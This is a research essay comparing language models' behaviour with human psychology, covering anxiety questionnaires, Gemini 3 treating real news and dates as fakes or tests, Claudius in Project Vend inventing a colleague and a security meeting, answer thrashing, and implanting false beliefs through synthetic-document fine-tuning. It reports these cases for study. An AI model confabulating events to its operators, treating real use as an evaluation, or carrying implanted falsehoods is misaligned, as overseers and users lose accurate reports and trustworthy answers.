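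Other researchers have given models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) used an anxiety questionnaire with 21 statements, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", and four answers from "almost never" to "almost always". Six of the 12 models tested gave consistent answers when the researchers reordered the options and rephrased the statements. Of those six, three had average scores similar to people's, two scored higher and one scored lower. The two that scored higher were the only models of the six that developers had not trained on human preferences.

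The researchers then put a short text before each statement, either a description of something that made a model anxious or a neutral fact. Reported anxiety was higher for all six models after the description than after the fact.

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire with possible scores from 20 to 80. Without any added text, its average score was 30.8, within the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. After a traumatic story about an accident, the average rose to 61.6. Mindfulness exercises lowered GPT-4's scores, though not to their original level. The University of Zurich cautioned in an announcement that it remains to be seen whether the findings apply to other models and longer conversations.

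The scores may reflect the model continuing the text in its context. If that text contains an anxious speaker, "often" is a likely answer to a statement about feeling agonized. The questionnaire that Coda-Forno and colleagues used is also meant to measure how someone *generally* feels, which a hundred words of text shouldn't change much. This makes it more likely that the answers described the text rather than a stable trait of the model.

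An effect on unrelated behaviour would help to answer this objection, so Coda-Forno and colleagues asked the models questions that invite stereotypes. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi on a phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using it. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information. Anxious texts increased biased answers, but neutral texts increased them about as much (by 0.62 and 0.71 in log-odds, after adjusting for anxiety scores). Much of the effect therefore seems to come from putting any text before the question. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores also produced slightly more bias overall, though not in GPT-4 or Claude 1. OpenAI has confirmed that the bias test was in GPT-4's training data.

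Self-reports can also disagree with the tone of a model's replies. In Jhaveri's experiment, Gemma's frustrated language almost disappeared once the user sent a neutral message, but its questionnaire answers still indicated negative feelings. This could happen if the answers summarise the whole conversation. People can also stay upset after they stop complaining, so the disagreement alone doesn't show whether Gemma reacts as people do.

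### Later Gemini and Gemma models

No published study appears to have repeated the rejection test on Gemini models newer than 2.5. An informal experiment from July 2026, *The Word 'Upset' Makes Models Act Upset*, tested three of them in a different situation. The model had to finish a sales report by the end of the day, but the user kept refusing to supply the data. The refusals alone produced little upset language from any model tested. The experimenter then told the models to call the user "Michael" instead of "Mike" if they were upset. After that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it was "incredibly upset" and begged for the data.

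The experimenter recognises that the instruction encourages the model to act upset, so the result is weak evidence about how Gemini reacts to frustration. It does support the objection to the anxiety questionnaires, because mentioning emotion in the context changed the tone even though the user's script stayed the same.

Dhoot and Shah retested Gemma more directly in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, an informal 2026 post, by rejecting Gemma 4's answers to puzzles and everyday requests. The frustration in its replies still rose over the conversation but stayed far below Gemma 3's. When they replaced the first six replies with more frustrated versions, Gemma 3 continued in the same tone, whereas Gemma 4 mostly returned to a calmer one. One frustrated reply thus seems much less likely to lead to another in the newer model, though the post gives few numbers and doesn't identify what Google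 changed.

Dhoot and Shah also compared Gemma 4's replies with the reasoning it wrote before them. As the rejections continued, the replies became more frustrated while the reasoning remained analytical. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both. The measurements were imprecise, but if the difference between Gemma 4's replies and reasoning is real, its remaining frustration may partly be a way of addressing the user. People also do this when they apologise at length to a customer while calmly working out what went wrong.

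## Erratic behaviour observed in deployment and during training

Soligo and colleagues tried to frustrate Gemma. Other humanlike reactions have appeared without anyone trying to produce them, and we know about them from a social media thread, forum posts, a company's account of its own trial, and searches of training records. Such reports can reveal behaviour that no experimenter would have thought to test, but they rarely include a comparison group, so it makes sense to start with the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

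### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished, he told the model that it was 17 November 2025, and it accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy realised that he had left the Google Search tool switched off. Once he turned it on, Gemini confirmed his headlines, wrote "Oh my god", apologised for gaslighting him and said that it was suffering from "temporal shock".

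Here a model rejected a series of true documents, although the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment nearly always repeated a single false sentence. One difference is that Karpathy was openly trying to convince the model, which raised the question of whether he was being honest.

Gemini's pretraining data reportedly ended in 2024. Almost everything it had learned from was written in 2024 or earlier, so 2024 was an easy guess, but a poor one, because a model is released some time after its data ends and people keep using it long after that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, gives May 2025 as the end of its public web data, nine months before release. A model that knows nothing about the date would do better to assume that about a year has passed since its data ended.

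A bad starting guess also weakens any evidence that comes later. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to the year being 2025, and judges that Karpathy's articles are ten times as likely to exist if he is honest as if he is playing a trick. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, which is still only about 9%. A model that had started at 90% would reach 99% on the same evidence. Further articles add little, since someone who can forge one can forge ten. Results from the model's own search tool don't come from the person under suspicion, which may be why they succeeded. (These numbers are invented, and Karpathy had no measure of Gemini's confidence.)

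Doubting a stranger can be reasonable, but it is harder to excuse Gemini's claims to see "dead giveaways" of forgery in images that were apparently genuine. Developers train models to resist users who try to fool them, and this may have made Gemini likely to answer any implausible claim by calling it fake. That is a guess, and outsiders can't check it without access to Google's training data.

### Real news treated as fiction or as a test

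Giving Gemini the date, or a search tool, did not always solve the problem. In the forum post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit their nonfiction newsletter about AI. The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation, gave the date as 18 November 2025. Gemini's reasoning treated this as an imagined future and the newsletter as fiction, partly because the newsletter mentioned GPT-5, which the reasoning treated as nonexistent. In another chat, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that Gemini 3 did not exist.

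In February 2026, another user asked Gemini who led the US Department of War, with search available. The answer, Pete Hegseth, was correct. But in its reasoning, the model had described the 2026 dates and the references to a second Trump term as signs of satire or an alternate reality. On other questions it supposed that somebody had simulated the search results to test it, or that the user wanted a forecast written as if it were news. The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway, so someone who read only the answers would have missed most of this. (Google shows users a summary of the reasoning, so some of the wording may not be the model's own.)

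A training cutoff explains why the model put the year at 2024, but not why it chose an elaborate theory about simulated search results over the simpler explanation that time had passed. A possible clue in the forum post is that Gemini 3 could reproduce the "canary string" of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The test files contain this unique string so that developers can find them and leave them out of training. This suggests that Google trained on test material, although the string may also appear on ordinary web pages. A model trained on many tests and invented scenarios has some reason to treat a new situation as another one. That assumption would often be correct during training but nearly always wrong in ordinary use.

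Gemini's suspicion may also extend beyond dates. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes how the two models behaved in the AI Village, a project in which AI agents work alongside each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro complained that its environment was more hostile than those of the other agents, and Gemini 3 described the Village as an adversary that adapted to thwart it. The article is about the models' quirks and does not report how often they made such remarks.

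### Is this denial?

In psychology, denial usually means refusing to accept a fact because it is painful. Nothing about the year 2025 should be painful to a language model, so the word fits Gemini poorly. A psychiatrist who assessed Claude for Anthropic looked for denial in this sense and for seven other psychological defences, such as projection and rationalisation. The test had 400 emotionally charged prompts and 75 controls, and another Claude model scored the replies. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, 2% of that model's replies showed a defence, compared with 15% for the older Claude Opus 4. The most common was intellectualisation, meaning excessive analysis in place of an uncomfortable feeling. Anthropic cautions that interpreting Claude's replies with these concepts is not evidence that the underlying processes are the same as in people.

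A closer human parallel is Jimmie G., a patient with severe amnesia whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in "The Lost Mariner". In 1975, Jimmie believed that it was 1945. When Sacks showed him a photograph of the Earth taken from the Moon, he assumed that Sacks was joking, because somebody would have had to take a camera up there. Like Gemini, he judged new evidence by old knowledge and found the evidence absurd. The causes are also roughly similar, since both had knowledge that stopped at a certain date.

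The conditions differ in two ways. Jimmie soon forgot any correction, while Gemini could use one for the rest of the conversation because it remained in the context. Jimmie's own body also gave him evidence of the date. When Sacks gave him a mirror, he saw the face of a middle-aged man and panicked, and he couldn't dismiss it as somebody's trick. A language model has no body that ages, so all its evidence about the date comes from documents, tools or other people.

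### The shopkeeper in a blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the vending-machine episode that Marks and colleagues mention. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, which they nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices, and talked to customers on Slack. The episode began when the model invented a colleague.

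On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking, but no such person existed. When a real Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to look for other restocking services. Overnight, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, in a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

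Then Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that somebody had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. It gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It notes that some of the setup was deceptive. For example, Claudius had been told it was communicating by email but had discovered that it was really using Slack. The December update to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) still calls the episode a "strange identity crisis".

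A fairly simple explanation is that the system prompt described the model as the owner of a vending machine, with a name, an email address and a home office. A later line described it as a digital agent and added that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it. In ordinary writing, shop owners with home offices are people, so most of the prompt suggested a human character despite that line. Once Claudius had written about visiting an address, having that claim in its context made similar claims more likely. The April Fool's story then removed the contradiction by explaining how an AI could have spent a day saying that it was human.

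This account covers the main events, but it doesn't explain why the trouble started on 31 March rather than another day. That question is easier to study in a model than in a person. If Andon Labs had saved the context from that afternoon, researchers could restart Claudius from the same point hundreds of times, with and without the exchange about Sarah, or with a clearer statement that it was a computer program.

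### Confabulation in people

Claudius's explanation resembles confabulation, in which people sincerely give false accounts of what they did or why. In a famous example from the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. His left hand, controlled by the right half, picked out a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

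Healthy people do something similar. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed participants photographs of two faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had.

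In both experiments, people explained an event that had really happened. Claudius also made up events, including the conversation with Sarah and the meeting with security. This is closer to the behaviour of some patients with memory damage, who may say they were on a business trip yesterday when they have been in hospital for weeks. Claudius's memory was also limited, because the shop's full history was too long for its context and it relied on notes. But we don't know whether a gap in those notes led it to invent Sarah. Language models also invent names and references in short conversations that fit entirely in their context, because the invented text is plausible.

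The claim about the blazer seems less human. People who confabulate usually make errors about their past or their motives, and false beliefs about what kind of thing they are would be rare even among patients. But a person can't become confused about whether they are a language model, so there is no ordinary human rate to compare with.

### Calculating 24 and writing 48

In the third case, the contradiction came from training. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that makes a model's reply to a problem more likely if it earns a high reward. For one geometry problem given to Claude Opus 4.6, training rewarded the answer 48 cm², although the correct answer was 24 cm². Training therefore pushed the model towards 48, while its algebra still led to 24.

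In a transcript that Anthropic published of what it calls "answer thrashing", the model reaches the equation −½*S* = −12, where *S* is the area. It calculates that *S* is 24 and then writes 48. It flags the mistake, recalculates, and writes 48 again. It then writes in capital letters that it has just typed 48 again, and suggests that a demon has possessed it. After one more correct calculation, it gives 48 as its final answer.

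This pattern can arise simply because different numbers can be more likely at different places in a reply. Straight after a line of arithmetic, 24 may be more likely, but when the model states the answer to this particular problem, the memorised 48 may be more likely. If it wrote 48 nine times out of ten at that point, it would need ten attempts on average to state the answer it had calculated, however confident it was in the calculation.

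A model also can't delete what it has written. A person can catch a wrong number before saying it, but each of the model's slips stays in its context, and the next sentence has to follow from it. A person who had written the wrong number five times might well be swearing by then, so a model trained on human writing could be expected to produce an outburst. The final answer of 48 matched the faulty answer key, so if that key was still in use, the reward would have made the whole reply slightly more likely, including the complaints.

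Internal measurements support the memory explanation for this transcript. Anthropic's researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much different patterns of internal activity contribute to a particular word. They traced the answer to a pattern that promotes the output "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. They also used a second model, trained to describe internal activity in words. It described the activity at one piece of the problem statement as representing a classic geometry problem whose standard answer was 48.

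Anthropic also found thrashing in Claude Mythos Preview over ordinary items such as variable names in code, and now attributes the behaviour to memorised sequences more broadly, not only to faulty answer keys. The model usually recovered and gave the user the right answer, but occasionally it gave up and returned something empty, such as a list with no items.

### How often it happened, and signs of emotion

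Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts and that it was about 70% less common in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%.

In Opus 4.6, a pattern of activity that researchers associate with panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement-learning episodes. That is about 15 times the estimated rate of thrashing, so most of these episodes didn't involve it. Anthropic reports that the pattern also appeared in many long stretches of reasoning with no distress in the text. It might represent something like alarm that the model doesn't express, or it might be a response to difficult problems in general, in which case "panic" is a misleading label.

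For Mythos Preview, researchers averaged such measurements over 40 cases of thrashing. Activity for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Activity for "calm" and "content" did the opposite. The rise began with the first error, when the model had presumably not yet written many complaints, so those complaints probably don't explain it. But as with Gemma's emotion scores, an early rise could simply mean that an outburst was coming.

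The same system card describes a case relevant to a question from the Gemma experiments, whether failure alone can produce distress-like output when no user is criticising the model. Mythos Preview received a simple question, but its tool for running commands returned no output. The model tried 847 times, using increasingly strange methods, and left comments in its code such as "This is getting desperate". Activity associated with frustration peaked during the first dozen or so failures, while activity associated with desperation built up slowly. Repeated failure can therefore produce distress-like output without criticism from a user, at least in this model and over a very long series of attempts.

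Anthropic did not expect answer thrashing to appear at any appreciable level in real use, but something like it appeared two months later, for a different reason. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, early prototypes of a new safeguard interfered with the model's abilities while it was running. This caused repeated reasoning failures, and deployed copies of Mythos 5 showed apparent distress that Anthropic describes as qualitatively similar to answer thrashing. The version of the safeguard that Anthropic launched did not increase distress, and Anthropic has since replaced it. A memorised answer can therefore produce this behaviour, and directly disrupting the model's reasoning seems to produce it as well.

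Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a related behaviour, in which a model commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times. Mythos 5.1 did this less than any other model measured. Responses with high uncertainty and repeated reversals were three to five times as likely to express distress. Only about 1% of the distress came from broken or impossible tasks, and the rest came from tasks that were hard to solve or check. Many of these reversals were probably genuine indecision, unlike the triangle case, where the model had settled on 24 but kept failing to write it.

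### Slips of action

People also do things they didn't intend when a familiar routine takes over. In a 1981 paper on such slips, the psychologist Donald Norman described someone who had recently been playing cards and who, while counting pages at a copying machine, went "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King". As in Mythos Preview, a well-practised sequence replaced the intended one after both had begun the same way.

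Opus 4.6 repeatedly identified its mistake but kept making it, whereas someone who hears themselves say "Jack" will normally laugh and say "eleven". People tend to make such slips when they are thinking about something else, so noticing the slip usually ends it.

Young children are a better match for that part. Philip Zelazo, Douglas Frye and Tanya Rapus (1996) had three-year-olds sort cards by one rule, such as colour, and then told them to switch to another, such as shape. Many could say where the cards should go under the new rule but still sorted them by the old one. This error resembles thrashing and perhaps has a similar cause, since the children followed an earlier habit instead of a rule they could state. But they had practised the old rule for only a few minutes and were not correcting themselves out loud each time. Nobody has given models and people the same task of this kind, so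 we can't compare the size of the effect.

### What single reports leave out

Several outlets covered Karpathy's conversation, including Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) and The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. All of them rely on his account, so they count as one observation. The separate user reports are more informative about frequency, since they suggest that other people met similar behaviour without much effort, but none of them gives the share of conversations in which it happened. Researchers could easily measure this by giving Gemini the same evidence about the date a few hundred times, with search on and off, and varying who supplies it.

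The thrashing estimates are better in this respect because Anthropic searched its training records systematically. Anthropic also sampled roughly 20,000 conversations with Mythos 5.1 on its chat service. The model's replies showed negative emotion in 1.5% of them, and 90.3% of those involved a failed task. This sampling could easily miss another episode like Claudius's, because the tool hides groups of conversations below a minimum size to protect users' privacy. In the earlier sample for Fable 5, Anthropic found that strong negative emotion was too rare to appear.

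People are also more likely to share the cases that look most human, so a collection of famous episodes will make models seem more like people than a random sample would. The accusation of gaslighting, the red tie and the demon all reached the public, but Karpathy would have had little to post if Gemini had answered "I have no information about 2025" twenty times in a row. Research on human slips has a similar weakness. In the 1970s, James Reason collected more than 400 slips by asking volunteers to keep diaries, but people can only record the slips they notice, and they may be more likely to record the funny ones.

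## How training changes the resemblance to people

A base model and the assistant model made from it share the same pretraining, so any difference in how closely they resemble people must come from post-training. Post-training changed distress-like output in Gemma in the opposite direction from Qwen and OLMo. A much larger study compares base and assistant models on human behaviour in general, and several groups have retrained models themselves to see what changes.

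### Predicting people's choices

For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It covers 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript records one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they answered. In one experiment, people saw compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed and another if it didn't. A model reads the transcript and, at each response, assigns a probability to every possible answer.

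The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, averaged over all responses, so lower scores are better. Suppose someone chooses between two buttons ten times and presses the left one seven times, in no particular order.

| Model's probability for "left" | Score when the person presses left | Score when the person presses right | Average score |
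|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 |

The model that assigns left a 70% probability scores best because that matches how often the person presses left. The model that assigns it 95% correctly rates left as most likely, but scores worse than a model that gives every option equal probability, because its three misses are penalised so heavily.

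Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, and the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. The differences were small, averaging *d* = 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. If the scores followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the instruction-trained model was worse than one from its base model about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

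Assistant models tend to give less varied answers than base models, and the table shows that overconfidence alone can badly worsen a score. But the 70% and 95% models both pick "left" every time, so both correctly predict the person's choice seven times out of ten. If post-training only made models more certain of the answers they already favoured, assistant models would predict people's choices correctly as often as base models do. They did so less often in experiments with a fixed set of options, so greater certainty can't be the whole explanation, though it may account for much of the gap.

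The gap has also grown across generations of instruction-trained Qwen models, from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Qwen's base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the assistants got worse. The growth fits Anthropic's suggestion that heavier post-training could move models further from the human characters they learned in pretraining. But Binz and colleagues followed only one family across generations, and another company's post-training could have had a different effect.

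The gap was largest for language tasks and reasoning problems. A simple explanation for the gap in reasoning is that developers reward correct answers, and a model that has learned to avoid the mistakes people make may also become worse at predicting them.

This is limited evidence about how models react to contradictory information. Most of the experiments in Psych-201 concern other behaviour, such as choosing between gambles, recognising words and learning from rewards. A few come closer, including one on how people update their beliefs about life events and one on how other people influence risk-taking, but Binz and colleagues don't report results for these separately. The task is also to predict a person's answers given their earlier ones, and a model could do that well and still react quite differently from a person when a user contradicts it.

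Post-training can also improve a model's fit to people's behavior. Centaur was trained on people's answers from an earlier, smaller collection that is now part of Psych-201. On experiments outside its training data, it predicted people better by an average *d* of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), more than twice the average loss from instruction training. Yet this training hardly helped with Schröder's reworded moral scenarios. It may have taught Centaur how people behave in typical laboratory tasks without making it much more sensitive to the details that people notice.

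### Simulating particular people

Researchers often try to make a model more human by giving it a persona to imitate. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript that gave the real participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and any available diagnosis or questionnaire scores. This hardly changed the predictions (*d* = −0.02 to 0.02 across models). The result was the same in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

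One possible reason is that the transcript already contains the person's earlier choices. After fifty gambles, someone's taste for risk is fairly clear, and their age adds little. The finding also concerns individuals, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that GPT-5.2, when playing liberals and conservatives, closely predicted how each group would respond to labels on headlines. A persona may help a model reproduce a group's average but be almost no help in predicting which members will depart from it.

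In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models given personas change their beliefs as people do. In the original experiment, people rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed with a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel. They then saw other participants' ratings and could revise their own. The researchers gave 12 models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 of these people, along with exactly what each person had seen.

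The models started with different beliefs from the people they were imitating. The correlation between a model's first ratings and those people's ratings was 0.31 at most. The models' distributions of ratings differed from the human one by 0.28 to 1.40 points on average, compared with 0.06 points between two random halves of the human sample. Reasoning models tended to disagree with the statements more than people did, and most of the other models agreed more.

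The models also changed their ratings more than people did. Proma and colleagues measured social influence as the correlation between how far a person's first rating was from their peers' average and how much the person then changed it. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and averaged 0.47 for the six models without extended reasoning. Eleven of the 12 models had a higher correlation than people, eight of them significantly.

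That sounds like the conformity in the group experiments, but the measure has a flaw. The first rating appears in both numbers. Imagine a model that ignores its peers and picks a new random rating the second time. If its first rating happened to be high, its peers' average is probably lower and so is its next rating, which looks like conformity. Provided the peers' averages vary no more than its own ratings, this model would score 0.5 or higher. The models could see their first rating, so they weren't answering entirely at random, but some of the apparent conformity may be plain inconsistency, especially as the researchers used a setting that makes answers more varied. (People are inconsistent too, which affects the human figure in the same way.)

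### Which stage a bias comes from

Comparing a base model with its assistant version shows whether post-training changed something, but not whether the training examples introduced a new bias or brought out one that originated in pretraining. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found stronger biases in models trained to follow instructions, including belief bias and the certainty effect, which is the extra weight people give to a sure outcome. This suggested that instruction training was the cause.

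Two years later, three members of the same team ran an experiment that separates the explanations better, reported in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction examples, one associated with each model. They trained each combination three times, with different random starting conditions. They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one designed to produce the bias. For instance, they might ask whether the share of a budget to allocate should exceed 74% before asking how large it should be.

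The biases appear to come more from pretraining than from the instruction examples, because models resembled each other more when they shared a base than when they shared examples. On average, the bias scores of models with different bases were 12% further apart than those of models with the same base. The difference was 4% for instruction examples and 1% for random groupings. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on different instruction sets showed the same pattern.

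On one measure of belief bias, both base models scored close to zero before instruction training. After each model's original instruction training, T5's score rose to 0.50 and OLMo's fell to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction sets, most T5 versions still scored above zero and most OLMo versions still scored below it. Instruction training therefore seems to bring out the bias, while the base model largely determines its direction. This also explains the 2023 result, since comparing models before and after instruction training would make the whole bias appear to come from that training.

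"Pretraining" here includes design and size as well as training text, because T5 and OLMo differ in all three. The groups also overlapped a good deal, since the difference in distance was 12%. The later training used only example conversations and tasks, without the preference ratings that people suspect of causing sycophancy. Nobody seems to have used the swap to study how models respond to an insistent user or a unanimous group.

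These results are compatible with Psych-201, because the swap shows which models resemble each other, while Psych-201 shows which resemble people. Post-training can make a model less like people overall, both by making some biases stronger than they are in people and by removing others.

### Training on contradictions

Training on a false statement changes the same weights that store everything else the model has learned. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects unrelated knowledge in three old and fairly small models: GPT-2 small (about 0.1 billion weights), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion).

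Clemente and colleagues first trained a model on 2,000 simple facts, such as an actress's mother tongue. Then they added 1,000 facts about invented people or other new subjects. In GPT-2 small, accuracy on the original 2,000 remained at about 93%, or above 98% when they changed only the parts of the network that earlier training had used least. Finally, they trained it on 1,000 statements that contradicted the facts it had just learned. None of these statements concerned the original 2,000 facts, but accuracy on the original facts collapsed, falling below 60% after as few as 10 to 100 contradictions. Protecting the heavily used parts of the network didn't prevent the damage. The larger models showed the same tendency.

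People who learn that Pluto is no longer a planet don't forget unrelated facts, such as their friends' birthdays. Clemente and colleagues use the same example to point out that people also remember the old classification and that it changed. Human memories do interfere with each other, but mainly when they share a cue. In a 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood, people learned pairs of items and then learned new partners for the same first items. Practice on the new pairs made them forget roughly half of the old ones. The models in Clemente's experiment lost facts that had nothing in common with the new ones. If this holds for current models, it is one of the sharpest differences from people in this literature.

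There are reasons to doubt that it does. With ordinary training, the models needed twice as many passes to learn contradictions as to learn new facts, and extra training causes forgetting regardless of its content. But the extra training isn't the full explanation, because the damage also appeared when the amount of training was equal. A more serious problem is that the models were trained on the contradictions as isolated sentences, with no other text mixed in. Developers normally mix new material with plenty of ordinary text, partly to prevent this kind of forgetting.

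In a newer experiment, *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) separated the effect of falsehood from the effect of training itself. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5 9B on false statements about capital cities and another on the matching true statements, with everything else equal. On 14,042 exam-style questions from many subjects, the copy trained on falsehoods scored 4.39 percentage points below the original model, but only 0.31 points below the copy trained on truths, a difference small enough to be chance. For false statements about the spleen, the loss was 8.0 points, 0.2 of which came from the statements being false. In this model, nearly all the general damage came from training on a narrow topic rather than from falsehood. Clemente's results may differ because the models are smaller or because the tests differ, but a contradiction doesn't seem to be destructive in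 every model.

### Saying a falsehood and using it

Tian and Rizoiu's main experiment tested whether a model that gives a false answer also relies on it. They trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 sentences for each country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of cases. Each model then played a guessing game with eight city cards. For each country, it answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the card that best matched its answers.

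| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked | Game picks the false capital | Same, after training on true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 21.3% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

A person who believed that Berlin was the capital of France would pick the Berlin card nearly every time. The models seem to have learned how a sentence ends more than a fact about France. The nearest human equivalent is perhaps a student who recites a formula they can't apply, but such students rarely keep applying the correct formula at the same time.

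In one version of the experiment, Tian and Rizoiu retrained misled Qwen models on the true capitals until they preferred the right answer at least 96% of the time. The corrected models' accuracy in the game was then 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing, while models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same retraining. This only superficially resembles the continued influence of retracted claims in people, who can still reason well but include the retracted cause in their reasoning. The corrected models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They mostly gave useless answers to the yes-or-no questions, as if the two rounds of training had damaged their ability to use what they knew about capitals. The low accuracy came from three runs with one small set-up, and when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones in training, accuracy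 after correction was 82.7%.

In a second part of the study, the model's behavior looks more human. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, and 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Most of these prompts didn't mention arson. The model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13.

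Memory researchers Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd have long argued that people store the gist of what they read separately from exact details, and that the gist lasts longer. The model's answers fit that description, and a further test supports the comparison by showing that the story could be separated from the figure, as it can in people. When Tian and Rizoiu corrected the number in the posts but kept the phrase "arrests for arson", the model still asserted such arrests in 58% of answers. When they kept the wrong number but described the cases as charges, it never asserted them.

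The same study offers weaker evidence that the model retained the information that the number was large. Late in training, it had almost stopped answering 183 but still gave counts above a cut-off of 50 or 100 in 86 of 96 checks. The true count was 24. But after neutral training, when it had not been trained on the posts, the model also gave counts that were too high in 68 of 96 checks, often 133, so most of the error can occur without misinformation.

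### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

The training text in the capitals experiment was extremely repetitive. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used a richer method, synthetic document fine-tuning. The researchers had a language model write tens of thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all took a false claim for granted. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 claims, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F) and that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.

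These models used what they had learned. When asked to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, the model trained on the cake claim worked from the higher temperature. It also defended the claim. The researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had Claude argue against the claims over four turns. The models held to most of the implanted claims in both tests. When the researchers instead put the same claims in a persuasive prompt, the model used them in its work but often abandoned them when challenged.

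This fits the experiments with false documents, in which several models dropped the claim when told to use their own knowledge. A model can set aside a claim in its context, but after training on many kinds of text that contain the claim, it treats the claim much more like anything else it knows. Slocum and colleagues found that variety among the documents was a main reason the claims carried over to new tasks. A lack of variety may also explain why the bare sentences about capitals carried over so poorly.

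Plausibility also mattered. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, were much easier to dislodge. The model trained on the cubic law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to find the errors in a text. People also resist claims that contradict what they know, but the conditions are hardly comparable, since nobody has had volunteers read 40,000 documents on one topic.

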